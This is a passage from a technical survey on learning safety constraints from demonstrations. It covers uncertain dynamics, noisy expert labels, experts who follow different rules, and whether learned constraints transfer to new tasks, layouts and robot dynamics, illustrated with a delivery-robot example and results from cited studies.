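Some of a learner's uncertainty concerns the environment rather than the expert's rules. If the robot doesn't know where each action leads, it can't tell how much reward the expert gave up by avoiding a route. Yue and colleagues study how a learner should explore to resolve this. Their algorithms estimate the set of all costs that would explain the expert's behaviour, rather than a single cost. When the dynamics are known, each cost in the set has the form

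$$c(s,a)=A(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a)+h(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s').$$

$A(s,a)$ is the extra reward from taking action $a$ once and then following the expert, compared with following the expert throughout. $\zeta$ sets the size of the cost. The terms with $h$ are the same kind of adjustment that earlier made different costs impossible to tell apart under fixed dynamics. They are zero for a hard constraint.

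The error in the estimated cost therefore comes from errors in the dynamics and in the estimate of $A$, which also depends on what the expert does in each state. These errors matter most when the expert gave up very little reward. The bound on $\zeta$ is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero size of $A$, so it is 100 times larger when that size is 0.01 than when it is 1. Errors also accumulate over a run. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in each cost can change a policy's expected total cost by 0.1.

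Yue and colleagues have two algorithms, BEAR and PCSE. BEAR explores to reduce the upper bound on the total error. PCSE explores only with policies that could still be optimal, so it does not use samples on behaviour that no good policy would need. In experiments they presented in July 2025, PCSE did better than other exploration methods.

However, the method keeps only the costs needed to explain the expert's behavior. An action the expert avoided gets no extra cost if it would not have earned more reward. On the robot's floor, C therefore counts as safe no matter how long the learner explores.

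### Wrong answers and unknown hazards

A Bayesian learner can allow for wrong answers by lowering a candidate's probability instead of discarding it. Suppose C has an even chance of being forbidden and the expert gives a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If the expert says that C is safe, the chance that it is forbidden falls to 10 per cent, and a second "safe" answer lowers it to 1.2 per cent. The second answer helps this much only if the errors are independent, and an expert who has confused C with another cell will probably make the same mistake again.

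When hazards are rare, an expert's mistakes can also produce more false alarms than correct warnings. If only 1 per cent of cells are forbidden and the expert is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a cell that the expert calls forbidden has only an 8 per cent chance of being forbidden. It may still be right to avoid the cell, but a learner that believed every such answer would mark many safe cells as forbidden.

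RLSF tolerates some wrong labels because it goes by the majority. If a hazard appears in ten segments and the evaluator wrongly labels two of them safe, its estimated probability of being safe is 0.2 and it stays forbidden. In the integer program of Chou, Berenson and Ozay, one such mistake would mark the cell safe. But the majority rule also causes RLSF's false hazards, since unsafe labels can outnumber a correct safe one.

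People may also be inconsistent about when they object. In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*, Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023) infer the constraint from when a person stops the learner because its behaviour looks dangerous. They use a probabilistic model of when people intervene, which matched real people's interventions reasonably well. As another safeguard, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer choose in advance how confident the learner must be, and their method shows when there are too few demonstrations to reach that level.

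None of this helps with a hazard that the learner cannot represent. Suppose cell C is safe by day but wet at night, when cleaners wash the floor. If the robot's description of its state leaves out the time, it might ask about C at noon, learn that it is safe and enter it at midnight. Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume that the designer has listed every relevant feature and that the person understands each one.

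Labels for whole runs partly solve this problem, because the evaluator can object to something that nobody thought to ask about. A person who watched a run at night would label it unsafe. But the states RLSF records don't include the time of day, and it would have to attribute the label to those states. It might therefore forbid C at all hours or, if most runs take place by day, never forbid it. It might also never show the evaluator the night run, because the run would not look new without the time of day.

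### Planning around the doubt

Sometimes no expert is available to answer, or there are too many uncertain states to ask about. If the robot then uses only states that are certainly safe, it may have no path to the goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) lets the robot enter uncertain states as long as the risk stays below a chosen limit.

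Their method finds every constraint of a given form, such as a union of boxes, for which the demonstrations are at least locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. It starts with a prior probability for each possible constraint, removes those that do not fit and rescales the rest. One version of the planner then looks for the best path that satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{path is safe})\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

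If the two candidates on the robot's floor are equally likely, a path through C that is otherwise safe has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If the risk must stay within 5 per cent, the robot has to go around C.

The probability applies to the whole path, so it depends on how the states are related. For a path that crosses ten cells, each with a 1 per cent chance of being forbidden, the risk is 9.6 per cent if the cells are independent. It is only 1 per cent if all ten lie in the same possible box, so that either all or none are forbidden.

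As the robot moves, it updates the probabilities with what it observes about the constraint and replans. In tests on a seven-joint arm and a quadrotor, this was safer and more efficient than the alternatives that Chou and colleagues tried. The guarantee depends on the prior, so if the designer underestimates how common hazards are, the true risk can be well above the limit. The method also helps a robot more if it can see hazards from a distance than if it discovers them only by touch.

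The robot loses reward every time it detours around C, whereas the expert's answer about C stays valid as long as the floor doesn't change. Suppose each detour loses 2 points and the robot would otherwise make 20 of them. If there is an even chance that C is safe, asking saves an expected 20 points.

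## When experts or tasks do not share one constraint

Combining demonstrations from several experts works only if the same rule applies to all of them. Suppose the delivery robot's building has a laboratory that technicians may enter and couriers may not. The robot has a courier's permissions but learns from both groups.

### One visit clears the room for everyone

A technician walks through the laboratory on the way to the post room. If the learner assumes a shared hard constraint, it concludes from this visit that the robot may safely enter the laboratory too, and so misses a hazard. Further demonstrations by couriers who walk around the laboratory do not correct the error.

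The learner must still account for the couriers avoiding the laboratory, and it may do so incorrectly. Suppose a courier's shortest route runs through the laboratory and then through a storeroom that no expert has entered, and the courier takes a longer way. The integer program described earlier requires at least one forbidden cell on the shorter route. Since the technician has cleared the laboratory, the program marks the storeroom as certainly forbidden. If the storeroom is open to everyone, it is a false hazard, and a single difference between the experts has caused both kinds of error.

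If the technician had crossed the storeroom as well, no map would satisfy the program's conditions. The designer would then at least know that the experts do not share a constraint or that another assumption, such as the courier being optimal, is wrong.

Kim and colleagues' neural network gives no such warning. It forbids a cell if learners visit it more than three times as often as experts do. If the shortest routes of ten experts all cross the laboratory, and ten learners all take those routes in the first round, the network would forbid the laboratory to everyone, including technicians, when three of the experts are technicians, but would allow everyone in when four are.

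The simplest remedy is to record each expert's role and let the constraint depend on it. The learner can then use a technician's visit as evidence about technicians only, but it has fewer demonstrations from which to learn each group's constraint. A robot that works with one partner can learn that partner's limits separately. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) tests this with two physically linked robot arms on moving bases. The share of the partner's constraints that the learner got wrong fell from 19 per cent after one demonstration to 0.9 per cent after eight.

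### Sorting demonstrations by type of expert

Recordings often don't include the expert's role. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, give the example of traffic data. Trucks and cars should keep different distances, but the vehicle labels may be missing or unreliable. Their algorithm, MMICRL, therefore sorts the demonstrations by type of expert and learns a separate constraint for each type.

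For each type $z$, a neural network estimates $p(s,a\mid z)$, which is how likely an expert of that type is to be in state $s$ and take action $a$. The algorithm assigns a run $\tau$ to the type that best explains the whole run:

$$z(\tau)=\arg\max_z\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\log p(s,a\mid z).$$

Technicians and couriers behave alike in the corridors, so those steps add about the same amount to both totals, and the result depends on the steps in or around the laboratory. The algorithm then learns a constraint from each group and trains a policy under that constraint. Training rewards each policy for resembling its own group more than the others, and the policy's runs help refine the estimates for the next round of sorting.

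Qiao and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots. In each test, some demonstrations showed the robot moving forward and others showed it moving backward, with opposite areas forbidden. The table shows how often the learned policies broke the constraint, with a slash separating the rates for the two types of demonstration.

| Simulated robot | One constraint for all | Sorting by single steps | MMICRL |
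|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% / 50% | 25% / 93% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 34% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 73% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 31% / 25% |

The problem with a single constraint was clearest for the ant, where the constraint suited one type of expert perfectly but failed the other in two thirds of runs. MMICRL did better on average for every robot, but the swimmer and the walker still broke their constraints often. Each figure comes from only three training runs. MMICRL also recovered after Qiao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20 per cent of the demonstrations in the first round.

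The designer has to choose the number of types in advance. In a small grid test, assuming three types when there were two did little harm, but assuming two when there were three left one type with the wrong constraint, and the violation rate rose to 33 per cent.

Sorting was easy in these tests because the robots moved in opposite directions. In a preliminary test based on recorded motorway traffic, one type of car had to keep at least 20 metres from other cars and the other at least 40. The learned policies kept more than 20 metres in the first case and mostly more than 40 in the second. But a driver who always stays 50 metres back obeys both rules, so nobody could tell from distance alone which rule that driver follows.

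Qiao and colleagues justify the sorting with a theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so experts who behave differently have different occupancy measures. The theorem does not establish why they behave differently. MMICRL assumes that all types have the same reward and attributes the differences to their constraints. If one group of couriers avoids a noisy corridor because they dislike it, the algorithm can learn a constraint that forbids this group from using it.

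### Different preferences under one constraint

Shah and colleagues make the opposite assumption in their algorithm, MOCI. All experts obey the same hard constraint, but they may value things differently. MOCI describes each run by a list of features $f(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass, and gives each type of expert $k$ its own weights $w_k$. For a set $C$ of forbidden states, the probability of a run that avoids them all is

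$$P(\xi\mid C)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\frac{e^{w_k\cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(C,w_k)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of runs that come from type $k$, and $Z$ makes each type's probabilities sum to 1. This is the noisily rational model of Scobee and Sastry with several unknown rewards instead of one known reward.

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how likely each run is to have come from each type.
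2. It adjusts each type's weights to fit the runs that probably came from it.
3. It forbids the unvisited state that most improves the fit across all the types together, and continues until the improvement falls below a chosen limit.

In the experiments, one simulated expert preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, while water was forbidden to both. MOCI received ten runs from each, shuffled and without labels. It learned the main preferences correctly and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary cells that neither expert had visited as forbidden.

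On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert. If each cell counts as either right or wrong, these errors correspond to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong cells out of 25. Most of this improvement remains when MOCI models only one type of expert. When Shah and colleagues tested this on the same mixed data, the average error over 50 repetitions was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, a small difference compared with the variation between repetitions. MOCI's advantage probably comes from learning the reward weights from the data, which it does even with one type.

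MOCI would fail in the laboratory example. It considers only unvisited states as possible constraints, so after the technician's visit it can't learn that the laboratory is off limits to couriers. If being in the laboratory is one of the features, MOCI can attribute the couriers' detours to a strong dislike of laboratories. The robot would then enter whenever a delivery was urgent enough to outweigh the dislike.

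MMICRL could therefore treat the grass-lover's dislike of rocks as a ban, which would make the learner too cautious. MOCI could make the more dangerous mistake of treating a ban as a dislike.

### Choosing how much risk to accept

Experts who obey the same rule can also differ in how close they come to breaking it. *DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) addresses this by learning a range of estimates of whether a run is safe, instead of a single estimate. The designer can then decide how cautious the learner should be in a new task.

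For each run, a neural network estimates the probability that the run is safe. Its output is a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, which shows how likely each value of that probability is. The designer sets a risk level $\lambda$, and the method averages the lowest share $\lambda$ of the distribution to get the conditional value at risk. At $\lambda=1$ this is the ordinary average, and lower levels give more weight to pessimistic estimates.

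Suppose the network gives a run through the laboratory a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1, which has an average of 0.8. The run's score at level $\lambda$ is then $0.8\,\lambda^{1/4}$:

| Risk level | Score for safety | Cost (1 minus the score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

DIAL first learns from demonstrations of several tasks, using random risk levels, while its policy explores as many different safe states as it can. It then keeps the constraint network fixed and trains the policy on a new reward at a single risk level. Yoo and Seo tried several values for this level and chose 0.1 for a navigation task with randomly placed hazards and 0.5 for the other tasks.

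The next table compares DIAL with a method that learns a constraint from each task and averages the constraints. It shows the average cost of the final policies in four new simulated tasks.

| Task | Limit on cost | Averaged constraints | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car up a hill | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Balancing a pole | 5 | 86.1 | 3.66 |
| Navigation around a fixed hazard | 10 | 74.7 | 4.32 |
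| Navigation among random hazards | 25 | 27.5 | 20.3 |

DIAL stayed within the limit in all four tasks. It earned clearly more reward than the averaged constraints in the first and last tasks, and about the same in the other two.

We can learn little from these results about experts with different constraints. The demonstrations came from trained agents that obeyed the same safety requirements, and those requirements also applied in the new tasks. In the laboratory example, one risk level would apply to everyone. A level low enough to keep couriers out would also keep technicians out, so no level would be right for both. A low level could still be a sensible default for a robot that does not know which group's rules apply to it.

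Choosing the level is also difficult. Yoo and Seo recommend a low level if the experts stayed close to the safety boundary and a higher one if they stayed well away from it. But a designer who doesn't know where the boundary is can't tell which case applies. Yoo and Seo also warn that a badly chosen level can make the learner too cautious or too optimistic.

### A rule, a preference or a mistake

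A designer needs to know why the experts differ before choosing one of these methods. A courier who walks around the laboratory may be forbidden to enter, may dislike the smell or may not have noticed the shorter route. A single demonstration fits all three explanations equally well.

Repeated demonstrations with different rewards can help. The next table shows how often an expert would go through the laboratory, depending on how many points the shortcut saves. The careless expert is allowed to enter but chooses noisily, and is more likely to enter when the reward is higher.

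| Expert | Saves 1 point | Saves 4 points | Saves 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden to enter | never | never | never |
| Dislikes entering, by 3 points | never | always | always |
| May enter on half of all runs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Careless, with no restriction | 62% | 88% | 99% |

The patterns are distinct only because each expert follows a simple model. In all three columns, someone who dislikes the laboratory by 20 points would behave exactly like someone who is forbidden to enter it. A stronger dislike remains possible however large a saving the designer tests. Until someone can determine whether the expert has a dislike or a ban, it is safer to assume a ban, because mistaking a dislike for a ban only loses the learner some reward, while a learner that mistakes a ban for a dislike will eventually enter the laboratory.

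A visit is just as ambiguous, since a person in the laboratory may be allowed there or may have broken the rule. Suppose one in 20 members of staff has permission. Those with permission take the shortcut through the laboratory on 95 per cent of runs, and the others do so by mistake on 5 per cent. After one visit, the chance that the person has permission is 50 per cent. If the same person goes in again on the next run, it rises to 95 per cent. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent from one run to the next. A courier who has never heard of the ban would go in every time, and the visits alone would not distinguish the courier from a technician with permission.

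*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) deals with careless experts by modelling every demonstrator as a mixture of one optimal and one suboptimal behaviour, in proportions that depend on skill. This works if demonstrators differ only in skill. Applied to the laboratory, the model would have to treat either the technician's route or the courier's as worse, although each is right for the person who takes it.

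*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour. It also predicts that its method, given suboptimal demonstrations, would learn different constraints under which those demonstrations look optimal. Liu and colleagues describe one way to identify a unique combination, which is to require both the reward and the constraint to be weighted sums of known features. The result is only as reliable as the choice of features.

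The most general result is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which proves that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how well the person plans. Observing the person in more environments does not solve this, and neither does preferring simple explanations, since some simple explanations are badly wrong. The result concerns rewards, but an unknown constraint adds even more possible explanations.

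The data therefore show why the experts differ only if the designer already knows enough about the other possible causes. For example, if the designer knows the rewards and knows that the experts are competent, a consistent detour is good evidence of a ban. Otherwise, someone has to ask whether couriers may enter the laboratory. The question should go to the person who sets the rule, because a courier who has never heard of the ban would say yes. Even then, the learner has to assume that the answer is honest and correct, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that assumptions of this kind cannot come from observation alone.

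## Whether the learned constraint holds in new tasks and environments

A designer who has learned a constraint on one floor will usually want to use it beyond the demonstrations. The delivery robot may get new destinations, move to another building or give way to a heavier model. Each change requires something different of the constraint:

| What changes | Example | What the constraint has to get right |
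|---|---|---|
| Reward | Deliveries to new rooms on the same floor | Every state that the new reward makes worth entering |
| Layout | A floor with wet patches in other places | What makes a state dangerous, not only where it was |
| Dynamics | A heavier robot or a more slippery floor | The hazard itself, without the margin the old robot needed |

A constraint can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, Kim and colleagues recovered the maze's walls as a map of positions. The map would work for a new goal in the same maze, but in a different maze the learner would avoid the places where the old walls stood. It therefore helps to test each kind of change separately, as Lindner and colleagues did when they gave CoCoRL new goals in one experiment and new dynamics in another.

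### New rewards: a constraint or a corrected reward

When only the reward changes, the designer has to decide whether to store what the learner inferred as a correction to the reward or as a separate cost function. Hugessen and colleagues showed that making the multiplier part of the cost simplifies learning. The learner can then add the result to any reward as a correction. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

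The correction is easier to learn than a cost function. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the upper bound on the number of samples needed is about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as large for a cost function, which is 100 times when $\gamma$ is 0.9. The extra samples are used to estimate which of the actions the expert avoided would have earned more reward.

But a correction only has to be large enough for the demonstrated task, so a new reward can outweigh it, which can't happen with a hard constraint. In the earlier two-path example, a new reward outweighed the penalty of 1.25.

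Yue and colleagues tested both methods in four grid worlds of 49 cells. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new environments, where the robot also moved at random twice as often. In these new environments, the robot entered forbidden cells when it used the corrected reward, but with the learned cost, violations fell towards zero and the reward approached the expert's. The simulated half-cheetah gave a similar result after a much smaller change, a 10 per cent rise in rewards and added noise in the robot's observations.

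A further test used a soft constraint in the first grid and changed only the reward for reaching the goal:

| Reward for reaching the goal | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Learned cost | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

These tests make it difficult for the correction to work, because the learner kept it at its old size while the rewards grew by up to 15 times. A designer can avoid this by keeping a threshold along with the learned cost and finding a new multiplier during training for each new reward.

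Yue and colleagues also prove that a learned hard constraint keeps the robot out of forbidden states under a new reward. The proof covers only actions that would earn more than the expert's choice in both the old task and the new one. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay out of C if a new reward makes C worth entering, because the method counts C as safe.

### New layouts: rules that refer to features

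A constraint can carry over to a new layout if it refers to features such as the distance to the nearest hazard. Cho, Jang and Park (2025) tested this in *ILCL* with rules about the order of events. In one task, a robot must always avoid red regions, and must avoid blue regions until it has reached a green one. They wrote these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

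Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning, is a game like that of Kim and colleagues, but with a formula in place of the cost function:

1. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas and adjusts the distances and other limits in them.
2. A formula's score is the share of the earlier learners' runs that break it. The score is zero if a single demonstration breaks the formula, and long formulas lose points.
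3. The program trains a new policy that seeks reward under the best formula, and adds its runs to the collection.

The policy needs information about which part of the rule currently applies, for example whether the robot has already reached a green region, so the program adds this information to the state.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In two navigation tasks, the new environments were larger, and their coloured regions differed in number, size and arrangement. In a wiping task, the surface became wavy. In the last task, a gripper had to insert a peg into a shallow hole. The hole was tilted by at most 10 degrees in the demonstrations and by 45 or 90 degrees in the tests.

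The study compared inverse logic-constraint learning with five other methods, and counted a run as a violation if it broke the true rule at even one step. Inverse logic-constraint learning had the lowest violation rate in the new environments, although it still broke the rule in 63.3 per cent of runs with the peg. The neural method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the methods of Jang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, and Option-GAIL all broke the rule in more than 85.9 per cent of runs in every task. Hier-AIRL did so in three of the tasks, and broke the rule less often in wiping, but there the robot frequently got stuck at the starting point.

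The comparison is weak evidence about transfer for the three methods that learn costs, because they also had high violation rates in the environments where they had learned. Their costs depend only on the current state and action, so they can't express "until". These methods could have represented the rule too if the state had included which regions the robot had already visited.

Cho and colleagues also examined one learned formula from each task. They counted only runs that obeyed the learned formula, so any violation came from a difference between that formula and the true rule:

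| Task | True rule | Runs that broke it | Reward (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Avoid red always, and blue until reaching green | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg in hole | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at the required stages | 11.2% | 0.95 |

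In the first navigation task, the learned formula kept the robot 0.205 units from red regions, where the true limit was 0.2. The peg formula led to violations in 11.2 per cent of runs here, compared with 63.3 per cent in the main test. This suggests that many of the failures came from policies that broke the learned rule. Cho and colleagues blame their training method, which can sacrifice some safety for reward, and say most violations were small. But these formulas were selected examples, so their average violation rate of 7.8 per cent does not measure the method's overall performance.

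A real robot arm also inserted the peg at tilts of −25, 60 and 90 degrees. It used a constraint learned in simulation, but it had to practise for four hours at each tilt to learn a policy that obeyed the constraint. Cho and colleagues report no success rate for these trials. Such practice could be dangerous where the hazard is more serious, because a robot can break a constraint while it is still learning to obey it.

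### New dynamics: what perfect data leave open

A change of dynamics can cause errors even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that knows the safety costs and has to infer the reward. For an expert who values randomness in the usual way, every reward that explains the behaviour has the form

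$$r(s,a)=\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)+\Big[h(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big]+\sum_i\xi_i\,c_i(s,a),\qquad \xi_i\ge 0 .$$

The first term comes from the expert's observed choices. The bracketed term is the adjustment that made different costs impossible to tell apart earlier. The last sum runs over the binding constraints, and its weights $\xi_i$ are unknown because we can't observe how much more the expert would have done without those constraints.

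Their example of a hidden preference has one state and two actions. The second action earns 2 more than the first, but the constraint allows it on at most 75 per cent of runs, and the expert uses the whole allowance. A learner can conclude only that the second action earns at least 1.1 more, since any larger difference would lead to the same behaviour. If someone then removes the constraint, the prediction depends on the reward the learner happened to choose:

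| Inferred advantage of the second action | With the constraint | Without the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 (true value) | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 75% | 99% |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward works for all nearby dynamics and all thresholds only if the learner has identified the true reward up to a constant. This holds however small the changes in dynamics are. If any reward is possible and there is more than one state, the learner cannot identify the true reward this precisely from one set of dynamics.

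The designer can solve the problem by restricting the class of rewards so that no reward in it, except zero, is a combination of the bracketed adjustments and the safety costs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells, with safety limits on two rectangles and two cells that gave a reward of 0.5. They removed the limits after learning and measured how much value the learner lost. The loss was practically zero when only the 20 edge cells could carry rewards, a restriction that met the condition, and 0.0017 when all cells could. Learners that had ignored the safety limits while inferring the reward lost 0.29 and 0.59.

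### What this implies for learned costs

The theorem is about rewards, but the same ambiguity affects costs. If we know the reward and not the cost, we can solve the equation for the cost, but the bracketed term remains unknown.

For example, the learner can assign a cost of 1 to each moment the robot spends on a wet cell, or to each move that, on the original floor, takes the robot onto the cell or keeps it there. Ignoring discounting, both versions give the same total on that floor unless a run starts on the wet cell. If the floor turns icy and a robot that tries to pass beside the cell slides onto it three times in ten, the first version gives passing an expected cost of 0.3, while the second gives it zero because passing was harmless on the original floor. A designer can rule out the second version by requiring the cost to depend only on the cell the robot occupies.

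A learner can also get the size of a soft cost wrong. Yue and colleagues give an example in which the true cost of entering a cell is 1 and the limit is 0.8, ignoring a discount that affects all the numbers equally. The expert never enters the cell, and a learned cost of 0.85 explains this equally well. Under new dynamics, the same route leads into the cell only 90 per cent of the time. Its true expected cost is 0.9, which is above the limit, but the learner calculates $0.85\times0.9=0.765$ and takes the route. An expert who mixed routes and used up the whole budget would have prevented this mistake, because entering the cell on 80 per cent of runs uses exactly 0.8 only if the cost is 1.

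Yue and colleagues also bound how much a learner can lose when it uses a learned cost under new dynamics. The bound grows with the error in the cost and with the difference between the old and new dynamics. However, one of its terms is divided by a constant that can be extremely small. If rewards minus weighted costs are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the weight on randomness is 1, this constant includes the factor $e^{-20}$, about two billionths. The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is too loose to certify a particular robot.

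If the designer can't collect more data or restrict the class, the learner has to choose among the remaining explanations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish methods that pick any reward that fits, methods that prepare for the worst one, and methods that use an average. They recommend an average for rewards, as a compromise between optimism and excessive caution. An average can be dangerous for safety costs. On the icy floor, the average of the two costs for passing the cell is 0.15, so a learner with a limit of 0.2 would pass it, although the true cost is 0.3.

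*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce errors caused by limited data. It compares a learner that first estimates the reward and then plans in the new environment with one that solves both problems together. In the first approach, an error in solving the equations for the old environment passes directly into the new plan. The joint approach cancels most of this effect when the error is small. The tests used a simulator of sepsis treatment and did not include a safety constraint.

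### Two cars and a wall

With a hard constraint, the main difficulty is the margin that the expert's dynamics require. Suppose two cars drive towards a wall. The first can reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second, and the second by only 2. A car with speed $v$ and braking rate $b$ needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable if it is closer to the wall than this:

| Speed (metres per second) | Car that brakes well | Car that brakes badly |
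|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 metre | 4 metres |
| 8 | 4 metres | 16 metres |
| 16 | 16 metres | 64 metres |

A safe driver of the second car never travels at 8 metres per second within 16 metres of the wall. The driver would behave the same way whether the rule was "do not hit the wall" or "do not go that fast within 16 metres of it".

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves in general that safe demonstrations can't distinguish a rule against failing from a rule against entering the backward reachable tube. The tube is the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failures themselves. An expert avoids failure exactly when it stays out of the tube, so both rules have the same best policies.

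The paper then shows that the game of Kim and colleagues settles on the larger set. In the first round, the learner has no constraint and explores at random, so it visits every state with some probability. The best classifier gives each state the cost

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)} .$$

The expert never visits states inside the tube, so the cost there is infinite. If the expert visits every state outside the tube, the cost there is finite, and the learner forbids exactly the tube. This requires a perfect optimiser and an expert who visits all the safe states, and no single task is likely to take the expert through all of them.

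More tasks under the same dynamics would improve the coverage but would not remove the margin, because every safe driver of the second car has to stay 16 metres away at that speed, whatever the destination.

The experiments used a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it off course. One version of the car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. Kim and colleagues' algorithm learned from about 200 tasks for each version. It learned a larger forbidden area for the less agile car, and this area was similar to the tube that a standard solver computed from the true obstacle. The remaining errors came partly from areas the experts had not covered. For the more agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle, which may explain why earlier tests with agile robots seemed to recover the true constraint.

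### Moving the constraint from one car to the other

The effect of the margin depends on the direction of the transfer. If the car with good brakes uses the constraint from the car with bad brakes, it has to stay 16 metres from the wall at 8 metres per second, although 4 metres would be safe. The states in between are false hazards. The car remains safe but loses reward, and if the route leads through a narrow gap, it may find no permitted path.

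In the other direction, the constraint lets the second car travel at 8 metres per second when it is 5 metres from the wall and can no longer stop in time. This is harmless if the car learns a complete policy under the constraint, because it will learn to start braking at 16 metres to avoid breaking the constraint later. But a safety filter that checks only the next step would intervene too late, because the constraint allows states from which the second car can't avoid a crash.

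The paper also claims that a constraint from a moderately agile car makes a less agile one too cautious, but this does not follow from its assumptions. The less agile car has the larger tube. If it starts outside that tube, it can stay outside it, and therefore outside the other car's smaller tube. The borrowed constraint therefore rules out nothing that the less agile car could safely do. These conclusions about transfer come from mathematical arguments, and the paper reports no test in which one car trained under the other's constraint.

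The margin helps a designer who will keep using the same car. A filter that uses the tube can check one step at a time, and training is faster because the learner has fewer policies to search. Calculating the tube directly takes a lot of computation and requires the designer to know the true hazard. The standard solver in the experiments used a grid of 8 million points for a state with only three dimensions.

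To make a constraint transfer to other cars, the paper suggests learning it from features that do not depend on the car's dynamics. In the wall example, the constraint could depend on position but not on speed. The car with bad brakes can still creep up to the wall, which shows that each position it visits is safe, so only the wall itself remains forbidden. This works if some task gives a driver a reason to approach the wall and if the true rule does not involve speed. Such a constraint would miss a speed limit near a school, because drivers pass the school slowly and the positions they visit would count as safe at any speed.

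### Agents that use tools

These transfer tests all took place in grid worlds, in simulators or on a single robot arm. None involved a language-model agent that uses tools, such as one that answers email and edits files. Yue and colleagues mention large language models only as a subject for future work.

An unfamiliar tool resembles a change in dynamics because it gives the agent actions that no demonstration contains. If the learned constraint penalizes a particular command for deleting files, it will not cover a new tool that deletes them as a side effect. A constraint that penalizes the loss of the file would cover both, if the agent can predict what the new tool will do. Researchers could test this by leaving some tools out of the demonstrations and counting violations with those tools separately from violations in new tasks with familiar tools.
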